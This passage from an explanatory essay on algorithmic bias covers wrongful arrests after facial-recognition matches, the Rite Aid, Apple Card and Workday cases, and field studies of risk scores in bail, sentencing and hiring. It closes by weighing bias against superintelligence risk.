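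2. In March 2019 the Michigan State Police used a still from the video to search a database of photographs. The software returned a ranked list of candidates. An expired driving-licence photograph of Williams came ninth, so the software had rated eight others as closer.
3. An analyst sent Williams's name to Detroit police in a report that described it as an investigative lead and not a positive identification.
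4. Detectives put the licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She had not witnessed the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. She picked Williams.
5. The police used her choice to obtain a warrant, and in January 2020 they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters.
6. They held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, Williams held it up beside his own face, and one of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

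The software made the first mistake, but several people then had a chance to catch it, including a contractor, a detective and the magistrate who approved the warrant. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the software would misidentify people "96 percent of the time" if officers relied on it alone. The figure was an opinion, but it shows that the force knew a match needed checking.

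In the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, the ACLU (2024) argued to the court that the photo line-up was not a real check on the software's match. The software searches a whole database for faces that resemble the thief's. The police then place the candidate it finds among five other photographs, which they choose for their resemblance to the candidate, not the thief. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to look more like the thief than anyone else in the line-up. A witness who picks the best likeness will choose the candidate almost every time, compared with one time in six for a witness who guesses blindly.

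Williams's case does not show whether race contributed to the error. In the accuracy tests, some algorithms produced more false matches for Black faces, and that may be why his photograph was on the list. But poor light and a cap might have produced a false match for a white thief too. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same search with comparable images of white suspects.

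Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law, according to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Facial recognition searches in Detroit have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). A fall that large would prevent most wrongful arrests even if each search were as risky as before, so a lack of new cases there would be weak evidence that the new rule works.

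### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away and says he had never been there. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case weeks later. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit gives the fullest account of how such a case is built, but no court has yet tested its allegations.

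An officer had used a phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The ACLU believes the search used these pictures, in which the suspect's face was turned away and partly in shadow. A sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search and reported "a 93% match on facial features". That number measures how similar the software found two photographs, not the probability that Dillon was the man. Several different people may score that high in a database as large as Florida's shared system, FACES, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022.

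The investigating officer then had a line-up shown to the restaurant's manager, who wrote that she was "100% percent sure" it was Dillon. She had been busy when the suspect approached the child, and had described him as a regular customer, although Dillon lived at the other end of the state. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. Dillon had told the officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the officer left all of this out of the warrant application but included the 93%.

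The ACLU initially also sued the Pinellas County sheriff, whose office runs FACES. The office replied that its training material is clear, that results "are never 'matches'", and that only the officer who made an arrest on that basis is liable (ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026)). The amended complaint no longer names the sheriff as a defendant. The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that called results "strictly investigative leads", but the ACLU says it gave officers no instructions on what to check before seeking a warrant.

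### Months in jail in other states

Several people have spent far longer in custody than Williams or Dillon. The table draws on the complaint in Dillon's case, Yu and Wessler's list, and TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

| | Arrested | Case became public | Time held | What could have cleared them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | 10 days | Pending DNA and fingerprint results |
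| Michael Oliver, Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | 3 days | Tattoos covering his arms |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma | June 2021 | April 2026 | 6 months | Posts placing her in Oklahoma |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | July 2025 | March 2026 | Almost 6 months | Bank records |

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud that another woman had committed with a fake army identity card. Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She was released on Christmas Eve after her lawyer produced the bank records, but by then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

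In September 2026 Lipps sued Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman on camera. She also alleges that the photograph used in the search came from the fake identity card, not the security footage, and that the detective did not disclose this. If so, even a correct match might have identified only the person whose picture the thief had used. According to the lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo had considered the same result too weak to support charges.

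### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar suit. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for allegedly trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also found "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

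The detective denies wrongdoing, and the facts are still unproven. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the detective would then have broken the law. Meredith also refused, for now, to grant qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke a clearly established rule. The decision does not bind other courts, and it does not settle how much corroboration is enough. In most of the known cases the police had some, either a line-up or an officer's own comparison of two photographs.

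### Fifteen known cases

In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Dillon the fifteenth, but he was already on Yu and Wessler's list of 14 in April. The added name appears to be Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office held for almost three months. Osorio is not on either list. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville case, that of a man called "Nick", who also seems to be missing from both lists. That makes at least 16 public cases, and probably 17.

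Counts of documented cases vary with the proof required. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported at least nine in March 2026, and the ACLU listed 14 a month later.

Most of the people arrested were Black. In all six cases known in August 2023, the person arrested was Black, according to Business Insider's *In every reported case where police mistakenly arrested someone using facial recognition* (2023). Later cases are more mixed, and both Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are white. Biometric Update suggests that more such cases could weaken the argument that the technology is biased. But that argument rests on tests with known faces, so more such cases should do little to weaken or strengthen it. The arrests of white people do show that careless police work can put people in jail even without racial bias in the software.

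### Why the list gives no error rate

Calculating an error rate from the list would also require knowing how many searches US police make or how many arrests follow, and nobody has counted either.

The missing total number of searches matters even more for comparing races. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of the 15 were Black and 3 were white. If 80% of searches were for Black suspects, the risk per search would be the same for both groups. If only 40% were, the risk would be six times as high for Black suspects. Three of the first six known cases came from Detroit, where more than three-quarters of residents are Black. A falsely matched person is usually the same race as the suspect, so even unbiased software would probably have led to mostly Black people being wrongly arrested there. Black people would still have borne most of the harm, but correcting bias in the software would not have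 remedied it.

The count of errors is also too low, by an unknown amount. In some cases, police never told defendants that they had used face recognition, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, so other recent cases may still be unknown. Errors are also more likely to be counted when the person arrested had a firm alibi. Someone who was home alone, or who accepted a plea deal to get out of jail, may never be able to prove the match wrong.

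In 2015 Jacksonville detectives searched FACES with a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine, and an analyst sent them Willie Allen Lynch's picture. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he was denied the records he needed to challenge it. He is not on the list, and the public record does not show whether he should be.

Concealing the use of face recognition can also damage a sound case. The ACLU of Ohio describes a murder investigation in which Cleveland police searched the home of a man named Tolbert and found evidence against him. The trial judge excluded the evidence because the warrant was invalid. According to the ACLU, the police had not told the judge who issued the warrant that they were relying on a face match. Prosecutors appealed. The match may have been correct, in which case a list of wrongful arrests would not include this one.

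### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

Shops have also used face recognition, with fewer checks than the police. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it from October 2012 to July 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and allegedly disproportionately misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Rite Aid in December 2023.

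According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid filled its watchlist with low-quality images, many from security cameras and employees' phones, and never tested the system's accuracy before installing it. After false alerts, employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. In one incident, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, a single image on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in more than 130 shops across the country. One person could not have visited all those shops in that time, so nearly all the alerts must have been wrong.

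The FTC had Rite Aid's own records, so it could look beyond individual stories. About 80% of the company's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with the cameras were in other areas. A shop in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the cameras. The FTC also alleged that false alerts were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Even with equal error rates, customers in areas where white people were not the largest group would have faced most of the false alerts, because most of the shops with cameras were there.

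Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in a limited number of shops. It settled and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security, so no court ruled on the facts.

### The Apple Card complaint

A complaint of gender bias in the Apple Card's credit limits turned out to be unfounded. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times the credit limit it gave his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a tenfold gap between his limit and his wife's. New York's financial regulator opened an investigation of Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

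In March 2021, the Department of Financial Services reported that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether by disparate treatment or disparate impact. It had examined the bank's records of nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and compared men with women of similar creditworthiness. For the people who had complained, the bank could cite lawful reasons for the limits, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

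Spouses who share a house and a tax return can have quite different credit histories, so the couples were not the natural paired test they had seemed to be. One spouse may hold the mortgage and the older cards while the other is only an authorised user of those cards, which counts for less. The law let the bank use credit histories, although gaps between them may reflect old inequalities between husbands and wives. The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, because staff could not explain the decisions to the people affected. An outsider without access to the records could not have told this case from one of real discrimination.

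### Mobley v. Workday

The largest pending US case concerns hiring software from Workday, which reportedly counts two-thirds of the Fortune 500 among its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected each time, according to BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters' coverage.

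Mobley and the other plaintiffs claim that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which would reproduce old preferences, much as Amazon's models may have done. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics, and that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

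The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact. In 2024 the judge accepted that a software company could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its product. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of many other applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools are biased.

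Mobley's own record is weak evidence on that point. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. An applicant who had that average chance on each of 100 independent applications would fail all of them about once in 2,700 times. With a 2% chance on each, the applicant would fail all 100 about 13% of the time. Mobley's rejections therefore suggest that his chances were below average, but don't show why.

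Some of the rejections came within hours, which suggests that no person read the application, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, can reject applicants just as fast. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. The college is a plausible proxy for race, but the direction of any effect is uncertain, because the chatbots that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates from Morehouse.

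To win, the plaintiffs will need to compare how often Workday's tools passed over similar applicants from different groups, using records that only Workday and its customers hold. They will also need to show that the same practice affected everyone in the class. If each employer configured the software differently, as Workday's defence implies, a bias found at one company may not exist at another.

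### Who has to publish what

The federal government used to be one of the main bodies able to demand such records. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could require an employer to hand over data on thousands of people, while a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the commission then moved to close the disparate-impact complaints it was investigating. The changes to federal rules described earlier went further. Workers can still sue, but Mobley took more than three and a half years to reach a request for a class action, and courts often keep the data in such cases confidential. The FTC's action against Rite Aid relied on a ban on unfair business practices instead of civil rights law, so the retreat from disparate-impact enforcement does not directly remove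 that route.

New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit. The main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects at the highest rate. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 15%/20% = 0.75. The summary does not have to show whether the rejected women were as well qualified as the selected men. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

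Few employers have published audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, so the published results are probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

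Disclosure rules in criminal cases vary by state. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that prosecutors had to give a defendant details of the face recognition search that identified him, and a state legislative committee has since advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. At least 20 US jurisdictions ban police use of the technology, according to the ACLU. Where disclosure isn't required, a defendant may learn of a search only if an officer mentions it.

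The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical records for regulators and report serious incidents. They will also have to list most high-risk systems in a public database, and public bodies will have to assess the effects on people's rights before using one. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The public will not have access to the technical records or to the section of the database that lists systems for policing and migration.

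## Field studies of decisions with and without a model

To learn whether models make outcomes more or less unequal, researchers have to compare them with people. A lawsuit may establish that a model harmed an applicant, but a recruiter working alone might have rejected the same applicant. Some studies replace the human decision-maker with the model, usually in a simulation. Others give the model's advice to a person who still decides, as courts do with risk scores. Results have been much more favorable to models in the simulations than in the courtroom studies.

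### Replacing New York's bail judges

Judges in New York City release white defendants before trial more often than Black defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimated that two-thirds of this gap remains between white and Black defendants who would have behaved equally well if released. The study found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average for their group. Any model should be compared with the judges' actual record rather than with a perfectly fair judge.

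In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues used about 555,000 New York cases from 2008 to 2013 to test whether a learned model could make better bail decisions than judges. Their main label was whether the defendant missed a court date, because under New York law judges were supposed to consider only that risk. This label is better than rearrest because courts record absences regardless of how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood.

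A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so there is no record of whether jailed defendants would have appeared if released. They may differ from released defendants with the same record, because judges also see things that are not in the files. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court. A strict judge with the same mix of cases releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers let the model choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, so the comparison uses only defendants whose outcomes are known. If six of those ten missed court, the model has also released 80 people, but only 12 missed court, compared with the strict judge's 15.

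According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than adding the riskiest defendants to those already jailed. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk defendants accused of something minor and jailing low-risk defendants accused of something serious. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and over half of those released missed court.

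In a full simulation, the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. These figures depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers tried several assumptions, including pessimistic ones, and the model still did better than the judges.

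The racial results depend on what the model's designers ask for. Each rule in the table jails the same number of people.

| Who decides | Fall in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57% | 32% |
| Model with no racial constraint | 24.7% | 60% | 30% |
| Model with equal release rates for each race | 23.0% | 49% | 33% |

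Without a constraint on release rates, the model would have slightly increased the Black share of the jail population. Requiring equal release rates across races lowered that share to the Black share of all defendants and reduced the improvement by less than two percentage points. But the designers would have to set a different threshold for each race, which is disparate treatment.

Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a model decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but letting it decide every case had ambiguous effects, depending on how much a community minds jailing people unnecessarily.

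### Kentucky's judges and the 2011 law

No court adopted the New York model, but Kentucky's legislature told judges to use a much simpler one. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 2011 version, a list of twelve questions with points attached. A pending case added 7 points, and having no verified local address of at least a year, an earlier misdemeanour conviction or a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the moderate range. One more point, for having no verified means of support, made the defendant high risk. Judges saw only the words "low", "moderate" or "high".

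In the months before June 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without requiring money. A new law then required judges to consider the risk score and recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that release without money bail rose by half for these defendants, which would take the figure from 32% to about 48%. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

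Kentucky judges already had the scores before the law, and Albright estimates that they were using them in about 80% of cases, so most of the change came from the recommendation rather than better predictions. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation alone. A likely reason is that the legislature shares the blame if it recommended release and the released person then commits a crime. Judges have less reason to worry about being blamed for jailing someone who would have behaved well, because the public can't see that mistake.

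The effect on jail releases was much smaller. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Many of the defendants who avoided money bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway. Release without bail had risen by 13 points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to old habits, The Intercept (2020) reported.

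Racial differences arose in how judges responded to the recommendations. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for different trends across the state's regions. These findings are compatible, since a racial gap in bail conditions need not produce a gap in who stays in jail. Neither finding is close to the large reductions in racial disparities in the New York simulation or to critics' predictions that risk scores would make jails much less equal.

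Results were more favourable in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The county released more defendants after reforms that included a risk score, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But it also changed other bail policies, so the results cannot be attributed to the score alone.

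### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the two changes cancelled out. Stevenson (2021), in a talk on *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, reported no net fall in imprisonment and no detectable gain in public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

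Young people reoffend more often, so their risk scores are high, but judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency and override the scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, take such overrides as a sign that judges had goals other than predicting crime, which is a defensible reason to depart from a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which is harder to defend because it may reflect the judges' own prejudice. Stevenson also found racial disparities in the scores themselves, so both the score and the override could disadvantage a Black defendant.

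In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, with slightly more reoffending. This was roughly what the legislature had wanted. In practice, judges used their discretion to protect some young defendants from a harsh score, but they also denied other defendants the leniency that the score was meant to bring.

### The Dane County trial

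Studies of Kentucky and Virginia have to separate the effect of the score from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. A randomised trial avoids this problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person but gave it to the court only if the case number was even. The score uses age and eight facts about the charge and criminal history, and comes with a recommendation of either release on a signature or cash bail. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The table shows the percentage of defendants released on a signature, calculated from their counts.

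| | Court did not see the score | Court saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white defendants | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The racial gap shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3, and the gender gap grew from 5.5 points to about 12. With this many cases, chance would typically move such gaps by four or five points, so neither change is convincing. Imai and colleagues call their evidence on gender suggestive and report little effect on racial differences. The results are also consistent with a real change in the racial gap of several points in either direction.

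Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the court's decisions with the score's recommendations in both halves of the trial. The two agreed in 70% of cases when the court had not seen the score and in 75.5% when it had, so the advice changed only about six decisions in every hundred. When they disagreed, the score's recommendation was usually harsher. Using the score alone would have led to many more unnecessary demands for cash bail than the court made. A large language model that the researchers tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

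Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it did not. But 28% of defendants whose scores the court saw were accused of a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose scores it did not see, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

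Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the score distinguished poorly between defendants, as those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low ones. Second, bail itself seemed to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post cash. If so, even a perfect score could have changed the behaviour of at most about 5% of defendants.

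The trial does not contradict the New York simulation, in which Kleinberg and colleagues let a stronger model decide whom to jail. In Dane County, an official received a weak score and could ignore it. The trial is better evidence about the tools that American courts actually have. Two reviews summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are consistent with its results. One pooled 22 studies and found small falls in jailing and reoffending, though more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. The other covered 21 papers and found little evidence that scores change racial disparities.

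### Good and bad overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm.

Part of the difference came from which facts in the case file judges relied on. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict much. The sample had only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people. A court could still use the method to learn which of its judges should have more discretion, though judges would surely resist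 this.

Judges can also interpret the same score differently depending on whom it describes. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges a written case and varied whether the defendant was relatively rich or poor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives the results.

| Chance of a jail or prison sentence | Without a risk score | With a risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |
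| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Seeing the score changed which defendant judges treated more harshly, from the affluent one to the poorer one. Perhaps they saw poverty as a partial excuse for the crime until they were considering risk, and then as a sign that the defendant would reoffend. An audit of the score would have found no bias, because the information was the same for both defendants. However, these were written cases, and the Dane County court showed no comparable shift by race.

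### Field experiments in hiring

Employers have given models more freedom to make decisions than courts have. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, the economist Bo Cowgill describes an experiment at a technology company hiring software engineers. Cowgill trained a model on past applications and, in randomly chosen cases, let its selections override the human screeners' decisions about whom to interview. The interviewers did not know whether the model or a screener had selected a candidate. Candidates whom only the model selected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept it. The model's candidates were also more productive once hired.

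The model favoured people without a referral, an elite degree or the usual experience, which is surprising because it was trained on the company's own records. Cowgill's explanation is that human screeners are inconsistent as well as biased. If they usually reject graduates of unknown colleges but occasionally let a few through, and those few do well in interviews, a model trained on interview results can learn to rate such graduates more highly than the screeners did. If the screeners rejected all of them, the model would have no such examples to learn from. The main results concern productivity and credentials, so they bear on race and gender only indirectly.

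*Hiring as Exploration*, by Li, Raymond and Bergman, looks at race directly. The study used records of tens of thousands of applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company to simulate two kinds of model. The ordinary kind selects the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The exploring kind adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the company has interviewed hundreds of people like candidate A but few like candidate B. The model estimates A's chance at 20%, give or take 2 points, and B's at 18%, give or take 8. The ordinary model selects A. The exploring model adds the margin to each estimate, giving 22% for A and 26% for B, so it selects B for an interview and uses the result to update its estimates for people like B.

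About 10% of the people the company's recruiters chose to interview were Black or Hispanic. On the same records, the ordinary model, which aimed only for accurate forecasts, would have cut this share to roughly 5% or less, while the exploring model would have raised it to more than 20%. Both models would have chosen more women than the recruiters did, and people with a better chance of being hired.

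This was a simulation, and like the bail data, it is missing outcomes, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done in an interview. The label also depends on interviewers, who may be prejudiced. If a model gives the bonus because of an applicant's race rather than an unusual degree or career, the employer risks a disparate treatment claim.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, or let them choose. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to get an offer (9.7%, compared with 8.7% after human interviews), 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to still be there a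 month later. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI.

About 3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported discrimination because of their gender, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. This is an improvement in how applicants felt they were treated, but it does not show that women's chances of an offer changed relative to men's. The AI only asked the questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about software that ranks or rejects people.

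### Following a biased recommendation

Employers often respond to concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested that safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Each shortlist included equally qualified white and non-white men, and most participants saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias.

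Participants who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose white and non-white candidates equally often. Those given biased recommendations favoured whichever race the recommendations favoured. They followed the most strongly biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes swayed by them. Taking an Implicit Association Test beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against a racial stereotype.

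These participants deferred far more than judges did in Dane County, partly because of their task. The CVs were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate, and the participants had no experience of the jobs and no stake in the result. A judge has a police report to read, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer to listen to, and years of habit. A busy recruiter with 300 similar CVs is probably somewhere in between. The 90% is best read as what can happen when a reviewer has no other reason to prefer one candidate, which is when a final human check would need to catch bias.

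### Repairing a model and repairing a person

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote both the New York bail study and the hospital audit, argued in the New York Times in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He had also run the best-known CV experiment on human employers, which took months of sending invented applications and could not identify which recruiters were prejudiced or why. Auditing the hospital score took a statistical analysis of existing records. Training the score on a new label removed most of the measured bias, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to change the minds of thousands of doctors or recruiters.

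The studies here mostly support the claim that bias in a model can be measured. Researchers could run the New York model with and without a racial constraint and compare the racial shares, which no one could do with a judge. The evidence that bias can be repaired is less consistent. A single constraint fixed the racial shares in New York on paper, and an exploration bonus did much the same for the hiring model. But Amsterdam's repaired welfare model was biased in the opposite direction when the city tried it on real applications, so a repair needs testing in use. Someone with access to the model also has to want it repaired. Where a person makes the decision, repairing the model corrects only the advice that person receives. Even a perfectly fair score in Wisconsin would have changed only about six decisions in a hundred.

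*The Algorithmic Leviathan*, by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, argues that a model many companies buy can shut an applicant out of all of them, while a prejudiced recruiter can shut her out of only one. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant half the time. The chance that all ten reject her is one in 1,024 if they decide independently, but one in two if they all rely on the same model with that error rate. The average employer is no more biased in the second case, and an audit of any one employer would give the same result in both.

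Discrimination by human recruiters varies between employers. When Kline, Rose and Walters sent applications to large US companies, the most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. An applicant rejected by one of those companies had a much better chance elsewhere. None of the field experiments followed applicants between employers that used the same model, so it is unknown how often shared software removes that better chance. Workday's records could show this if the court orders their release.

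How far an error spreads also depends on whether people follow the model. Kentucky gave every judge in the state the same score and recommendation, but within five years judges had returned to local habits, which undid more than half of the change. The effect of a racial error in that score would have faded similarly. In the University of Washington experiment, however, participants' choices reproduced almost all of the bias in the recommendations. Shared software is therefore most dangerous, and repairing it would do the most good, where it rejects people automatically or where the person checking it has little time and little other information.

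## Is bias a greater danger than killer robots?

Field studies can show whether a model makes decisions fairer, but Knight's headline compared bias with a separate danger, killer robots. The reasoning behind the headline has four premises.

1. Biased models already affect people's lives in medicine and law.
2. The problem is likely to grow as models spread, and almost no one is trying to correct it.
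3. Superintelligent machines are not imminent.
4. A danger that is already here is more important than one that is not imminent.

If all four premises are true, bias is more important than superintelligence, "at least for now". Knight never stated the fourth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it, and it is the easiest to doubt. A town that needs twenty years to build a flood wall has to start long before the flood, even if potholes will do more damage in the meantime. Similarly, someone who thinks learning to control a superintelligent machine would take decades could accept the first three premises and still want that work to come first.

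### Weapons and superintelligence

"Killer robots" usually means autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In August 2017 Elon Musk and more than 100 other founders of robotics and AI companies warned the United Nations about such weapons in an open letter. Knight used the phrase differently, and the subtitle of the article in MIT Technology Review refers to "super-intelligent killer robots". An example Knight gave of "more fanciful warnings" was Musk's claim that AI was a bigger threat than North Korea and could lead to a third world war. Musk's warning about war concerned countries competing for the best AI, and that competition could lead to war without any machine becoming superintelligent.

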